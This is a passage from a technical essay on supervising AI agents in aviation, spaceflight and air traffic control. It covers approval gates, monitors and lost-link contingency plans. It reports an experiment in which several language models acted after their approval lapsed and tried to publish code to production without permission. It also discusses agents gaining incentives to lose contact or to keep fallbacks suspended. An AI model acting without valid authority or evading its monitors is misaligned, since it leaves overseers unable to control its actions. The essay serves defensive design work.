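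Researchers disagree about whether the approver has to be a person. *SatMend* (2026) mentions a simulated satellite control room in which Campanelli and Hiebl gave a language model access to command tools but required an operator to confirm each command. *PHOENIX* (2026), a design for recovering failing satellites, instead has one AI model write the commands, another check them for safety and a third approve them. All three are copies of the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on different data. They probably miss some of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a command is safe than agreement among three engineers.

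An approval also has to cover exactly what the agent does. If a flight controller approves "the 10:00 burn" and the agent then recalculates the burn's direction, nobody has approved the burn that takes place. To prevent this, the gate can store the approval with a digest of the plan, a short code that changes if anything in the plan changes. Before releasing the command, the gate computes the digest again and checks that the two match.

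This is a common fault in ordinary software agents. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three widely used agent products. In 12, an approval did not cover the action the agent carried out, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it.

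### Approvals that go stale

A flight controller might approve a burn at 09:00, based on the orbit data available then. At 09:40, new tracking data show another object closer than expected. At 10:00, the approval is still genuine and the digest still matches the unchanged plan, but the burn is no longer safe. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls such an approval "authentic yet stale" and recommends rechecking it immediately before any consequential effect. The gate then marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot reuse it.

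An expiry time helps but is not enough alone. D'Agati and colleagues give the example of a language model that issues a command to restart a conveyor belt. While the command waits for confirmation, a worker pauses the line to clear a jam. The command may be only a second old, within any reasonable time limit, and still be dangerous, so the gate has to check the state of the line again.

In their experiments, which used software controllers, where the gate made this last check mattered most. A gate that read a copy of the line's state always left a gap, because the state could change after the gate read it. Such gates missed pauses that arrived between a few milliseconds and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller, in the same cycle that started the belt, closed the gap, and only for facts that the controller itself kept.

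Old data has larger consequences in space. The control room's copy of the spacecraft's state is some twenty minutes old for a rover on Mars, and can be hours old for a small satellite between passes. The spacecraft should therefore check preconditions about its battery or attitude on board, just before the thruster fires. It cannot do the same for collision forecasts, which depend on tracking data on the ground. The best available remedy for those is probably to give each forecast a short expiry time and block the burn once the forecast expires.

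A fact can also change and then change back. If the battery drops below 60% and recovers, a simple recheck will miss the drop. To catch it, the computer can keep a version number that goes up with each change, and refuse the command if the number differs from the one the approver saw. Whether it should refuse depends on the case, because a brief dip may not matter or may be the first sign of a failing cell.

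Version numbers can easily make the gate too strict. If changes arrive at random at a rate λ and the gate takes a time Δ between its two readings, it refuses a perfectly valid command with probability

1 − e^(−λΔ).

If the number goes up with every new telemetry value, once a second, and Δ is three seconds, the gate refuses 95% of valid commands. If the number goes up only when one of the command's own preconditions becomes true or false, say once an hour, the gate refuses fewer than one in a thousand.

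Separate checks can also all pass when no valid approval exists. Suppose the flight controller approves a burn based on version 7 of the orbit data, approves it again for version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. A poorly designed gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval based on the current data. The version 7 approval passes the first check and the withdrawn version 8 approval passes the second, although no live approval covers the current data. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval to satisfy every condition, and gives a computer-checked proof that this rule prevents approvals from being combined in this way, provided that the systems issuing them are honest and the policy lists the relevant facts.

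An experiment by Santos-Grueiro, though it involved software services rather than spacecraft, gives little reason to rely on an agent to notice that its authority has lapsed. It tested five models on software tasks, with the authorization rule in the prompt. When the models received timely notice that an approval had changed, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while the open models Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have checked for the change. In a further test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code to a production system after losing permission. A publishing service that checked only whether the code had changed let through all twelve attempts, while one that rechecked the permission let through none.

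When there is doubt, a gate should block a command to restart or fire but let a command to stop through. D'Agati and colleagues' gate releases a stop command without checking its age or preconditions, even if it cannot read the state of the plant. It also cancels earlier pending commands to the same machine, so that an old restart cannot undo the stop. A satellite's gate should treat the command to enter safe mode the same way. It is much less clear what "stop" means for an aircraft in flight.

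### A simple monitor for a complex function

A gate can block a bad command, but an aircraft may also exceed its limits while carrying out a good one. Run-time assurance addresses this by monitoring the vehicle continuously. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "Simplex architecture", a term Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Sha described it in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. A sophisticated controller that engineers cannot fully verify normally flies the aircraft, and a much simpler one that they can verify takes over when needed.

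ASTM turned this into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it as F3269-21, which it lists as active. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the work among several components:

- The **input manager** checks incoming data before the other components use them.
- The **safety monitor** compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or the output of the complex function, with fixed limits.
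- The **switch** passes on commands from one source at a time, and only the monitor can change the source.
- The **recovery function** is the verified backup. It might make a drone hover, or fly the route that the operator has set for a lost link.

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the edge of what is safe. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the trigger, the monitor switches from the complex function to the recovery function. The recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the trigger, so the complex function can resume, or it may only hold it between the two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the run-time assurance has failed.

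The designer also has to work out where this protection exists. If *R* is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and *M* is the set in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, the protection covers only their overlap, *R* ∩ *M*. The standard requires the operator to stay within that overlap. A monitor that works only in daylight and a recovery function that works only in light winds leave the aircraft unprotected at night and in storms. This is another form of the problem of incomplete limits, though here the designer at least has to identify the gaps.

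This approach is attractive for AI because the guarantee does not depend on the main controller, which here is the AI agent. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. An operator could in principle replace the agent's AI model every month and keep the same monitor. The guarantee does depend on the mathematical model of the vehicle, so the proof no longer applies if the real vehicle deviates significantly from that model.

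Run-time assurance moves the work of certification to the monitor and the logic that decides when to switch. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues write in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that the monitor must meet the highest assurance level the function requires. This could suit developers in Europe, where EASA has said it would not at first accept machine learning at the two highest levels. The learned part could stay below those levels, while conventional software meets them. But ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and a monitor that has to intervene every few minutes would be a poor basis for a safety case.

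### How early the monitor must act

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross. Suppose a drone flies straight towards one at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its braking distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m.

If the monitor and the motors need half a second to respond, the drone travels another 10 m in that time. The monitor must therefore act when the drone is 60 m from the fence.

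Suppose that a supervisor does the monitor's job instead, and needs 10 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and press the button. The drone covers 200 m in that time, so the supervisor must start to act when it is 250 m from the boundary. In a square field one kilometre across, the drone can fly at full speed in any direction over 77% of the area with the monitor, but over 25% with the supervisor.

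Both distances increase with speed. At 40 m/s, the monitor has to act 220 m from the boundary and the supervisor 600 m from it, so a supervisor could not keep the drone inside the same field at all. Weaker braking also increases the distance needed. If a tailwind or a worn motor reduces braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs about 77 m to stop from the original speed, and a monitor that acts at 60 m lets it cross the boundary by about 17 m. The designer has to assume the worst braking the drone might have, which makes the fence more restrictive even in normal conditions.

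For the same reason, a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor has to keep the vehicle out of all such states. The recovery action depends on the vehicle. A car can brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its recovery function might fly a circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft near another one might move to an orbit that keeps the two apart without further burns. In the German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project, a study of low-altitude cargo drones, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence, so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area.

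### Filtering commands instead of switching

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter intervenes earlier and more gently, by adjusting the agent's commands. The designer first defines a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink any further. A margin that starts at *h*₀ and obeys this rule never falls below *h*₀e^(−α*t*), so it never becomes negative. If the agent's command breaks the rule, the filter looks for the closest command that does not. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, it minimizes the squared difference between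 the two.

For the drone, let *h* be the distance to the fence. Under the rule, the drone's speed towards the fence may not exceed α*h*. With α = 0.2 per second, it may approach at up to 20 m/s when it is 100 m away, 10 m/s at 50 m and 2 m/s at 10 m. It has to brake hardest at the start, at 0.2 × 20 = 4 m/s², which is the most it can manage. With a larger α, it could keep its speed for longer but would then have to brake harder than it can. The filter's reliability therefore depends on checking that the vehicle can always obey it.

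If we ignore the half-second delay, this filter starts to slow the drone at 100 m, whereas the switch doesn't act until 60 m. The designer can recover most of that 40 m by subtracting the braking distance from *h*, but this makes the mathematics harder. Filtering is less natural for an agent that works with whole actions, such as "turn 30 degrees". Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues write that guardrails that can act only on waypoints, and not on the low-level controls, tend to intervene more often than necessary and can enforce fewer kinds of limit.

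### False alarms, repeated switching and bad sensors

A cautious trigger makes crashes less likely but false alarms more likely, and people tolerate few false alarms. During the development of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, one pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. An AI agent without the right credentials cannot switch off its monitor, but its operator can, or can widen the limits to stop complaints about false alarms. ASTM recommends that the designer set an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, which forces someone to make the trade-off before there is schedule pressure.

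Control can also switch back and forth between the monitor and the agent. The drone reaches 60 m, the monitor brakes, the drone drifts back to 61 m, and the agent accelerates again to deliver its parcel beyond the fence. The usual fix is to return control at a different point from where the monitor took it, say at 90 m, or to keep the recovery function in charge until a person has looked at the problem. For an AI agent, the second option seems better in most cases, because moving the aircraft back to a safe distance would not correct a misunderstanding of the task.

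Several monitors may require different actions at once. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, and may break the geofence while avoiding the ground. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is more complex, costs more and takes longer to develop.

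A monitor is of little use if it shares a faulty sensor with the agent. Suppose both use the same satellite positioning, which places the drone 100 m further inside the fence than it is. A monitor set to brake 60 m from the fence will follow its rule correctly, but the drone will already be 40 m outside when it starts to brake. Flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted on a single faulty sensor, with fatal results.

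Under F3269-21, the input manager checks for impossible values and for readings that contradict each other or the known physics of the aircraft. This catches a compass heading of 400 degrees, but the monitor needs a second, independent source to catch a wrong position that is plausible. Torens and colleagues describe this check for ADS-B, the radio signal in which aircraft report their own position. The signal is precise but can be wrong or forged, so an unmanned aircraft may manoeuvre automatically only after another sensor has confirmed the track. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in height, among other conditions, and the aircraft must repeat the comparison every ten seconds. The same rule is a good one for the satellite agent, which is why its heater needs temperature sensors that agree.

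### Actions within the limits that are still wrong

A correctly enforced envelope still permits mistakes. The satellite agent could photograph the wrong city, or make a 0.05 m/s burn in the wrong direction after a flight controller approves the wrong plan. The fuel cap and the Sun limit will not prevent either error, because neither limit depends on what the operator was trying to achieve.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can keep an agent within its limits. A system can check whether a plan matches the user's intentions before it observes its surroundings. It needs sensor data to check whether the current situation permits the plan, and it can tell whether the vehicle stays within its physical limits only during execution. The paper therefore proposes a separate check at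 each stage. It explains persuasively why a speed monitor cannot detect a misunderstood instruction. It does not show that anyone can build a reliable check of intentions, and it lists turning informal intentions into verifiable rules as an open problem.

If each of the three checks holds with probability 0.99, and nothing is known about how their failures are related, the probability that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 0.97. Up to three plans in a hundred could therefore have some failure, although many of those failures would be harmless. Aviation normally requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The hard limits must therefore still provide most of the protection against anything that could destroy the vehicle, with the check of intentions as an addition.

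A partial remedy is to watch for signs that the agent is in a situation it can't handle. Some researchers are testing "Cognition Envelopes", which check an agent's reasoning as well as its commands. On the CubeSat, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues evaluated a statistical "watchdog" that predicts from activity inside the neural network whether the network will meet its goals. The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds, as it turned away to avoid the Sun. Nearly six minutes of warning would be very useful to a supervisor, but this was a single scenario that resembled the data used to build the watchdog. The team left a full analysis of its safety guardrails to later work, so the published flight results show that the network behaved well but not that the guardrails would have caught a failure.

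The envelope can also change with conditions. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and a maximum time before the next checkpoint, all of which shrink when conditions get worse. If one of the satellite's two star trackers failed, the agent might lose permission to turn the satellite by itself but keep control of the heaters, and have to report at every pass instead of once a day. Software should be able to reduce the agent's authority immediately, without human approval. A person should decide whether to restore it, and can first find out what went wrong.

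## What happens when the link or a supporting system fails

An action envelope normally depends on a supervisor who can approve, veto or take over. When the radio link to an aircraft or spacecraft drops out, the supervisor can do none of these, and the onboard software has only the instructions it already holds. Engineers had to solve this problem long before anyone wanted to put an AI agent on board. In both aviation and spaceflight, a timer starts when contact is lost, and the vehicle switches to a prepared plan when the timer runs out. The timer is much shorter for an aircraft, which covers a kilometre in about ten seconds, than for an interplanetary probe, which can usually coast for days without harm.

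### How an aircraft loses its link

The first international standards for the C2 link became applicable on 26 November 2026, as Volume VI of Annex 10 to the convention that founded ICAO. ICAO adopted them on 1 March 2021, according to its *Adoption of the first edition of Volume VI to Annex 10* (2021). Each country puts the standards into its own rules. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) is a consultation draft that copies the volume directly, and the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) has the same definitions.

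The volume defines the normal, interrupted and lost states. With the plan and the recovery, an episode goes like this:

| Stage | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The link lets the remote pilot manage the flight actively and in time | – |
| Interrupted | The link has fallen short, but for less than the lost-link decision time | Back to normal, or on to "lost" |
| Declared lost | The interruption has outlasted the decision time | The aircraft system or the remote pilot declares the loss |
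| Contingency plan | The link is still unusable | The aircraft signals the loss and flies its prepared plan |
| Recovery | The link works again | The remote pilot has to act before the state returns to normal |

The definition of an interruption covers a link that is discontinuous, too slow or unreliable in what it delivers, as well as one that goes silent. Near a busy airport, a link that delivers every command four seconds late could therefore count as interrupted.

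ICAO requires only that the decision time suit the operational and safety needs of the airspace. By April 2026 it had also not published performance figures for the link, according to *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026). Diotalevi represents IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, on the ICAO panel that wrote the standards. The delay in the link might force controllers to keep remotely piloted aircraft further apart than other traffic, especially around airports. Diotalevi would consider this a major defeat, because the panel had assumed that controllers could treat these aircraft like any others.

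The operating rules are also running later than the link rules. Diotalevi reports a recommendation to postpone Part IV of Annex 6, which covers operators of remotely piloted aircraft, until November 2030. *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026), a note from the Council of the European Union, lists a postponement on ICAO's agenda for that spring. Volume VI leaves several important details, including how a pilot resumes control after a lost link, to the operations manual that Annex 6 requires. For some years, operators may therefore have to follow an international standard for the link while only national rules, if any, cover the manual.

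The standards also assume that a remote pilot is at the other end of the link. They count a link as normal if its performance allows the pilot to manage the flight, whether or not the pilot is doing so. If an AI agent in the pilot station sends routine commands while the pilot has fainted or left to deal with another aircraft, every indicator still shows normal operation. An operator that uses such an agent would need a separate check on the pilot, such as a prompt that only a person can answer, and should treat a missed answer much like a lost link.

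### Telling controllers what the aircraft will do

A contingency plan protects other traffic only if controllers know about it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction* says that the operator of an unmanned aircraft flying out of its pilot's sight in controlled airspace must brief the affected control units before the flight, including on what the aircraft will do if it loses its link. According to CFI Notebook's training notes in *Lost Link*, a plan should include at least a route, altitudes, points where the aircraft can circle, communication procedures and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

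The aircraft then has to signal that it has started the plan. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026) adds a transponder code, 7400, that identifies a remotely piloted aircraft with a lost link on the controller's display. Aircraft already had codes for a general emergency (7700) and a radio failure (7600). *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, makes a good argument that a separate code lets an aircraft still signal that its situation has got worse if its engine later fails as well.

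The new code, 7400, will take time to become reliable. CFI Notebook warns that older systems may still send 7600. The Fijian amendment requires only transponders certified from 2030 onwards to maintain the alert for 7400. The code also doesn't show controllers which plan the aircraft is following, so the preflight briefing remains essential.

Much of this copies the way airliners handle a failed radio. In the procedure that IFATCA (2025) quotes, the pilot follows the filed route to a navigation aid near the destination, circles there, begins descending as close as possible to the last approach time the controller gave, and lands within about half an hour if possible. The controller can keep other aircraft out of the way because the flight plan already shows what the pilot will do next.

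The US standards body RTCA has tried to make uncrewed aircraft behave uniformly when they lose their control link. Its *Guidance Material* (2023), also called DO-400, covers uncrewed aircraft on instrument flight plans. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link* quotes Martin Koschel, an engineer who worked on DO-400, as saying the group started from the principle that predictability is critical to safe flying. Other pilots and controllers should be able to anticipate what the aircraft will do without knowing its type or operator. At the time, the FAA was documenting lost-link procedures for each aircraft in lengthy waivers and had not yet considered DO-400 for official use.

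### How long to wait

With a short decision time, the aircraft often abandons its flight for an outage that would have ended by itself, but a longer one increases the time it flies with nobody in control.

As an illustration, suppose that a link suffers *λ* = 2 outages an hour and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* = 5 seconds. The probability that an outage lasts longer than the timer *T* is e^(−*T*/*m*), so the average time between false declarations is

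e^(*T*/*m*) / *λ*.

If the aircraft flies at 100 m/s, different timers give these results:

| Timer | One false declaration about every | Distance flown before the aircraft reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.4 hours | 0.5 km |
| 10 s | 4 hours | 1 km |
| 20 s | 27 hours | 2 km |
| 30 s | 200 hours | 3 km |
| 60 s | 81,000 hours | 6 km |

Waiting 30 seconds instead of 10 before declaring the link lost makes false declarations about 55 times rarer, but the aircraft flies three kilometres in that time instead of one. Three kilometres is about a third of the five nautical miles that controllers keep between aircraft. A company with 50 aircraft in the air would still have a false declaration every four hours, and each time a controller would have to rearrange traffic around an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it.

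The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the mean outage lasts 10 seconds instead of 5, the 30-second timer gives a false declaration every 10 hours instead of every 200. Real outages are also unlikely to follow a single distribution, because a brief signal fade and a hill between the aircraft and the antenna can cause outages of very different lengths. If one outage in twenty belongs to a second group with a mean of 60 seconds, and the rest still average 5, the 30-second timer gives a false declaration about every 15 hours. A 60-second timer extends this only to 27 hours. When long outages dominate, adding a second link helps much more than lengthening the timer.

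An operator therefore needs data on its own outages. Volume VI requires a log of every interruption and loss, with the time, the aircraft's position and the probable cause where practicable. It does not explicitly require the duration, which is the most important figure for the calculation. Operators could probably work out the duration from the electronic record of link messages, but they have to keep that record for only 30 days after an ordinary flight.

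The danger of waiting also depends on what the aircraft is doing. Flying three kilometres along a cleared, straight route at cruising height is usually harmless, but flying that far on a heading the pilot meant to change in ten seconds, to stay clear of another aircraft, could be very dangerous. A timer that changes with the phase of flight therefore makes sense, provided that controllers know the values.

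### Spacecraft that wait for Earth

A spacecraft far from Earth receives no commands most of the time, so silence alone is weak evidence of a fault. Its command-loss timer restarts its countdown with each valid command. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the receiver, the antenna or the spacecraft's orientation as a possible cause of the silence. It then works through a list of remedies, such as switching to the backup receiver, trying another antenna and turning towards Earth, and pauses after each in case a command gets through.

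The right timer setting depends on the contact schedule. A probe that is contacted once a day and must tolerate three missed contacts in a row needs a timer of more than four days, while an aircraft might use a 10-second timer. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and controllers send few or no commands to spacecraft there for roughly two weeks. They have to lengthen the timer beforehand, or the spacecraft will start switching from healthy equipment to backups.

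The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or the ground team has forgotten to send a command. Voyager 2's receiver trouble began in 1978 with a forgotten command. An AI agent on the ground creates the opposite problem if it sends a trivial command every morning, because the timer then never runs out, even if no engineer has looked at the telemetry for a month. It would be safer to add a second timer that resets only when a person releases a command, and to revoke the agent's permissions when that timer runs out.

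A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually enters safe mode. It stops the running command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and listens for commands from Earth, often over a slow but reliable radio channel. This works well because a probe coasting through space has few urgent decisions to make. Spacecraft engineers have, in effect, chosen to reduce the software's authority when something goes wrong, even though being so far from help is a reason to give it more.

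Orbit insertion is an exception. A probe arriving at a planet has to slow down by firing its engine at the right moment and for long enough that the planet's gravity captures it. If it enters safe mode halfway through and shuts down the engine, it flies past the planet. When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, its engine had to burn for about 96 minutes. A radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers who saw the engine stop could not have sent a command back in time.

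For critical engine burns, engineers disable most of the triggers for safe mode and replace them with responses that keep the burn going. If the computer restarts, it resumes the sequence where it left off. If the main engine fails, a backup takes over on spacecraft that have one, as Cassini did. When the engine on Japan's Akatsuki probe malfunctioned at Venus in December 2010, the probe tilted and the onboard computer cut the burn short. Akatsuki missed the planet and had to wait five years for another attempt, which succeeded. The spacecraft survived the shutdown, and continuing the burn with a damaged engine might have been worse.

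An agent's envelope should name a fallback for each phase of the mission instead of a single "stop". Airliners do a mild version of this by holding back many warnings during the take-off run, when distracting the crew may be more dangerous than the fault. Someone other than the agent should decide when to suspend the ordinary fallback, and the suspension should have a fixed end. Otherwise an agent that puts too much weight on finishing its task could declare every task critical to keep the fallback suspended.

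### Clearances that stay safe in silence

Air traffic control cannot put a sector into safe mode. If the controller's radio or an AI agent at the controller's desk fails, the aircraft keep moving, and each crew continues to follow the last instruction it received. NATS therefore teaches trainees to give clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

In one example from Carvell and colleagues, an aircraft needs to climb but another is in the way. Unless the two are separated vertically or laterally, they could collide later, even if they are far apart now. The controller therefore clears the first aircraft to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below the second. In another example, the controller first turns the second aircraft to pass behind the first, which can then climb.

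The controller could instead clear the first aircraft all the way up and stop it later if necessary. This is more efficient when it works, because the aircraft doesn't have to level off halfway, but it makes safety depend on a second message that might not get through. The controller could be busy, another transmission could block the call, or the pilot could mishear it.

The rule suits software agents very well, and the instructors who assessed Project Bluebird's prototype agents graded them on it. It is also easy to make the rule a precondition for releasing a clearance. The gate first projects every aircraft forward on its current instructions and checks each pair for a loss of separation. A sector with 15 aircraft has 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. If an agent that passes this check then stops working, at whatever moment, the traffic it leaves to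 the supervisor will be safe for a while.

The operator should state how many minutes the clearances must remain safe after contact is lost. An aircraft on a fixed heading will eventually enter the next sector without its controller expecting it, and an aircraft that descends to a safe level still needs somewhere to land. Storms can also make pilots deviate from their clearances, so the projection should include some margin for error.

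### More authority or less?

When the link is lost, an onboard agent may be the only part of the operation that can detect the weather ahead. This has led to two opposite views on what the agent should be allowed to do.

One view is that the agent's authority should shrink to a fixed plan when the link fails. Controllers can move other aircraft out of its way if they know its route, but they can do little if it keeps changing course. A fixed plan is also far easier to test before the flight. Another reason, which applies especially to AI, is that whatever broke the link, such as a power fault or jamming by an attacker, may also have affected the agent or its data, with nobody left to notice. An agent that pursues goals and gains authority whenever it loses contact would also have an incentive to lose contact.

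The other view is that a plan written hours ago can't account for what has changed since. An aircraft following it might fly into a thunderstorm that formed after take-off, or head for an airport whose runway has closed. Human pilots get more discretion in an emergency. International rules require a pilot whose radio fails in clear weather to land at the nearest suitable airport, which takes judgement. Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when its pilot can't, also chooses the airport itself.

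In current practice, even the most predictable plan for a lost link allows the aircraft to depart from it briefly. Diotalevi writes that a remotely piloted aircraft's detect-and-avoid system, which spots other traffic and steers around it, stays active after the link is lost. The aircraft may therefore react automatically to anything that comes close, including a military jet sent to intercept it.

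I find the case for shrinking an agent's authority after a failure stronger in busy airspace, because a controller can move the other aircraft but the agent can't coordinate with all of them. The case is weaker over an ocean, where few aircraft are nearby and the weather has hours to change. In deep space, there is no traffic to surprise, and the main argument for a fixed plan is that waiting usually does little harm.

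A short menu that the operator, the supervisor and air traffic control approve before departure gets most of the benefit of both. For a remotely piloted cargo aircraft, it might have four items:

- Continue on the filed route, if the destination is open and the fuel reserve is intact.
- Fly to a named alternate airport on a set route, if the destination is closed or a storm blocks the way.
- Circle at a named point for up to 30 minutes, if the link is likely to return.
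- Fly to a termination point over empty ground, if the fuel will not reach a runway.

The agent can choose only from a fixed menu of four options, and the number of times it switches between them also needs a limit. If the agent may switch at most once, it can follow 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 different sequences, and testers can simulate them all under many conditions. If it may switch up to three times, there are 160 sequences. A two-minute gap between announcing a change and turning would give controllers time to react.

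When an aircraft loses its link and the AI agent on board must choose between two airports, the agent should base its choice as far as possible on facts that people on the ground also have, such as the weather reports for both airports and the aircraft's fuel at last contact. The remote pilot can then work out the likely choice and telephone the controller, even without hearing from the aircraft. If the choice depends on a storm that only the onboard radar can detect, the aircraft has to broadcast its choice.

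A menu of options goes out of date, just as a fixed plan does. While the link works, the agent can propose updates when conditions change, such as when an alternate airport closes, and the pilot can approve them and pass them on to the controllers. If the link then fails, the aircraft's menu might be twenty minutes old instead of six hours old. Reviewing these updates gives the supervising pilot more work in ordinary operation, which is probably why some operators would prefer the fixed plan.

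### When something other than the link fails

A working link is of limited use if the agent's other sources of information fail. Satellite navigation is the most vulnerable of these. According to the Council of the European Union, ICAO's governing council in November 2024 repeated its serious concerns about interference and expects more of it. Jamming blocks the signal, so the receiver shows that something is wrong. If spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, the aircraft may follow its lost-link plan correctly but in the wrong place.

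One jammer can affect several radio bands, so an aircraft could quite plausibly lose its control link and satellite positioning together. The lost-link plan therefore needs a version that works without satellite positions. An airliner can fall back on inertial navigation, which measures the aircraft's own movements and drifts by very roughly one nautical mile an hour. A small drone's cheaper sensors can become useless within minutes, so its plan may be to land at once.

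Clocks can fail in the same way. Volume VI requires messages on the link to carry the time, and many systems get the time from navigation satellites. A false time could make an expired approval look current, or make the gate refuse a valid stop command as too old. The gate should use its internal clock to measure how long an approval has been open, because that clock doesn't jump when the outside time changes.

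A data feed that stops is easier to handle than one that keeps supplying old values. A storm moving at 30 knots covers five nautical miles in ten minutes, so a detour based on a ten-minute-old radar picture may go through it. Like collision forecasts, data from every feed needs an expiry time, after which the gate treats any precondition that depends on that data as false.

Protections that people assumed were on board may also depend on remote services. In an earlier report of the same title, Diotalevi (2024) objected that ICAO's draft allowed outside providers to supply detect-and-avoid as a service, with some of the equipment on the ground. IFATCA wanted every aircraft to be able to avoid others automatically without outside help. This seems right, since a service delivered over a radio link will tend to fail just when the aircraft needs it.

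Many AI agents have the same weakness, because the model that does their reasoning runs in a distant data centre. If that connection fails, the agent's reasoning stops partway through a task. The agent may have obtained a clearance for a detour but not yet loaded the new route, so the controller expects a turn that the aircraft doesn't make. Designers can borrow the controllers' rule and arrange each sequence so that it is safe to stop after any step. The monitor and the gate must run locally so that they still work when the model is unavailable.

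A smaller model on board could take over, but it would behave differently from the large one, sometimes in ways that nobody tested. The operator should treat it as a separate agent with a narrower envelope. A slow answer is also a failure if the situation changes before it arrives, so the agent needs a time limit on the model's replies, and the gate should discard any plan that arrives late.

Backups help only if they fail independently. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Two independent services with that reliability would both be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If both depend on a cable that is out for one hour a year, they would both be down for more than an hour a year, and the second service does very little to reduce the risk from the cable.

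The supervisor also needs a way to reach the vehicle that doesn't go through the agent. An aircraft could have a ground radio as well as a satellite link, and a satellite could have a second ground station with its own command software. Volume VI allows a C2 link to combine several links or networks, and requires the remote pilot to know that a new link or network performs well enough before switching to it. The pilot should practise the switch so that problems such as an expired backup password are found before an emergency.

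### Returning to manual work

When an agent in a control centre fails, people have to take over its work, and they can usually do less of it. In August 2023, for example, NATS's manual procedure for flight plans could handle only a small fraction of normal traffic. An operator that plans traffic around the agent's capacity therefore needs a way to reduce traffic before people become overloaded.

Suppose, for illustration, that a controller can manage 20 aircraft with an agent's help but only 12 without it, and each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. The agent fails when the sector holds 20 aircraft. About 1.7 aircraft leave each minute (20 / 12), so if no more enter, the traffic falls to 12 after about five minutes. But neighbouring sectors cannot stop sending aircraft instantly, and if they need three minutes, the controller has more traffic than one person can manage for about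 eight minutes. The clearances the agent issued before it failed must therefore keep all the aircraft apart for at least that long.

The operator could avoid the problem by never accepting more than 12 aircraft, but then the agent adds no capacity. It could also keep a second controller on call. The least attractive choice is to make no preparations and assume that people will cope if the agent fails.

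People also have to stay able to do the work themselves. A controller who has supervised an agent for two years may remember the rules but be out of practice at planning for and talking to 12 aircraft at once. Regular sessions without the agent, on quiet shifts or in a simulator, would help. Some sessions should begin with the agent failing during busy traffic, because taking over a half-finished plan made by the agent is harder than starting with an empty sector.

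### What expires, and how control comes back

Some of an agent's permissions make sense only while a supervisor can reach it. The clearest example is permission to act unless vetoed, because a dead link produces the same silence as consent. The countdown to action has to stop as soon as the link is interrupted, without waiting for anyone to declare it lost.

A reasonable set of rules for an aircraft could look like this:

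| What the agent holds | During an interruption | After the link is declared lost |
|---|---|---|
| A veto countdown | Stops | Ends, and the action lapses |
| An unused approval | Waits | Expires |
| Permission to act alone | Covers easily reversible actions only | Covers the approved menu only |
| The controller's last clearance | Stays in force | Stays in force until the agreed plan departs from it |
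| Rate and cumulative counts | Keep running | Keep running, with no reset |
| Collision avoidance | Stays on | Stays on |

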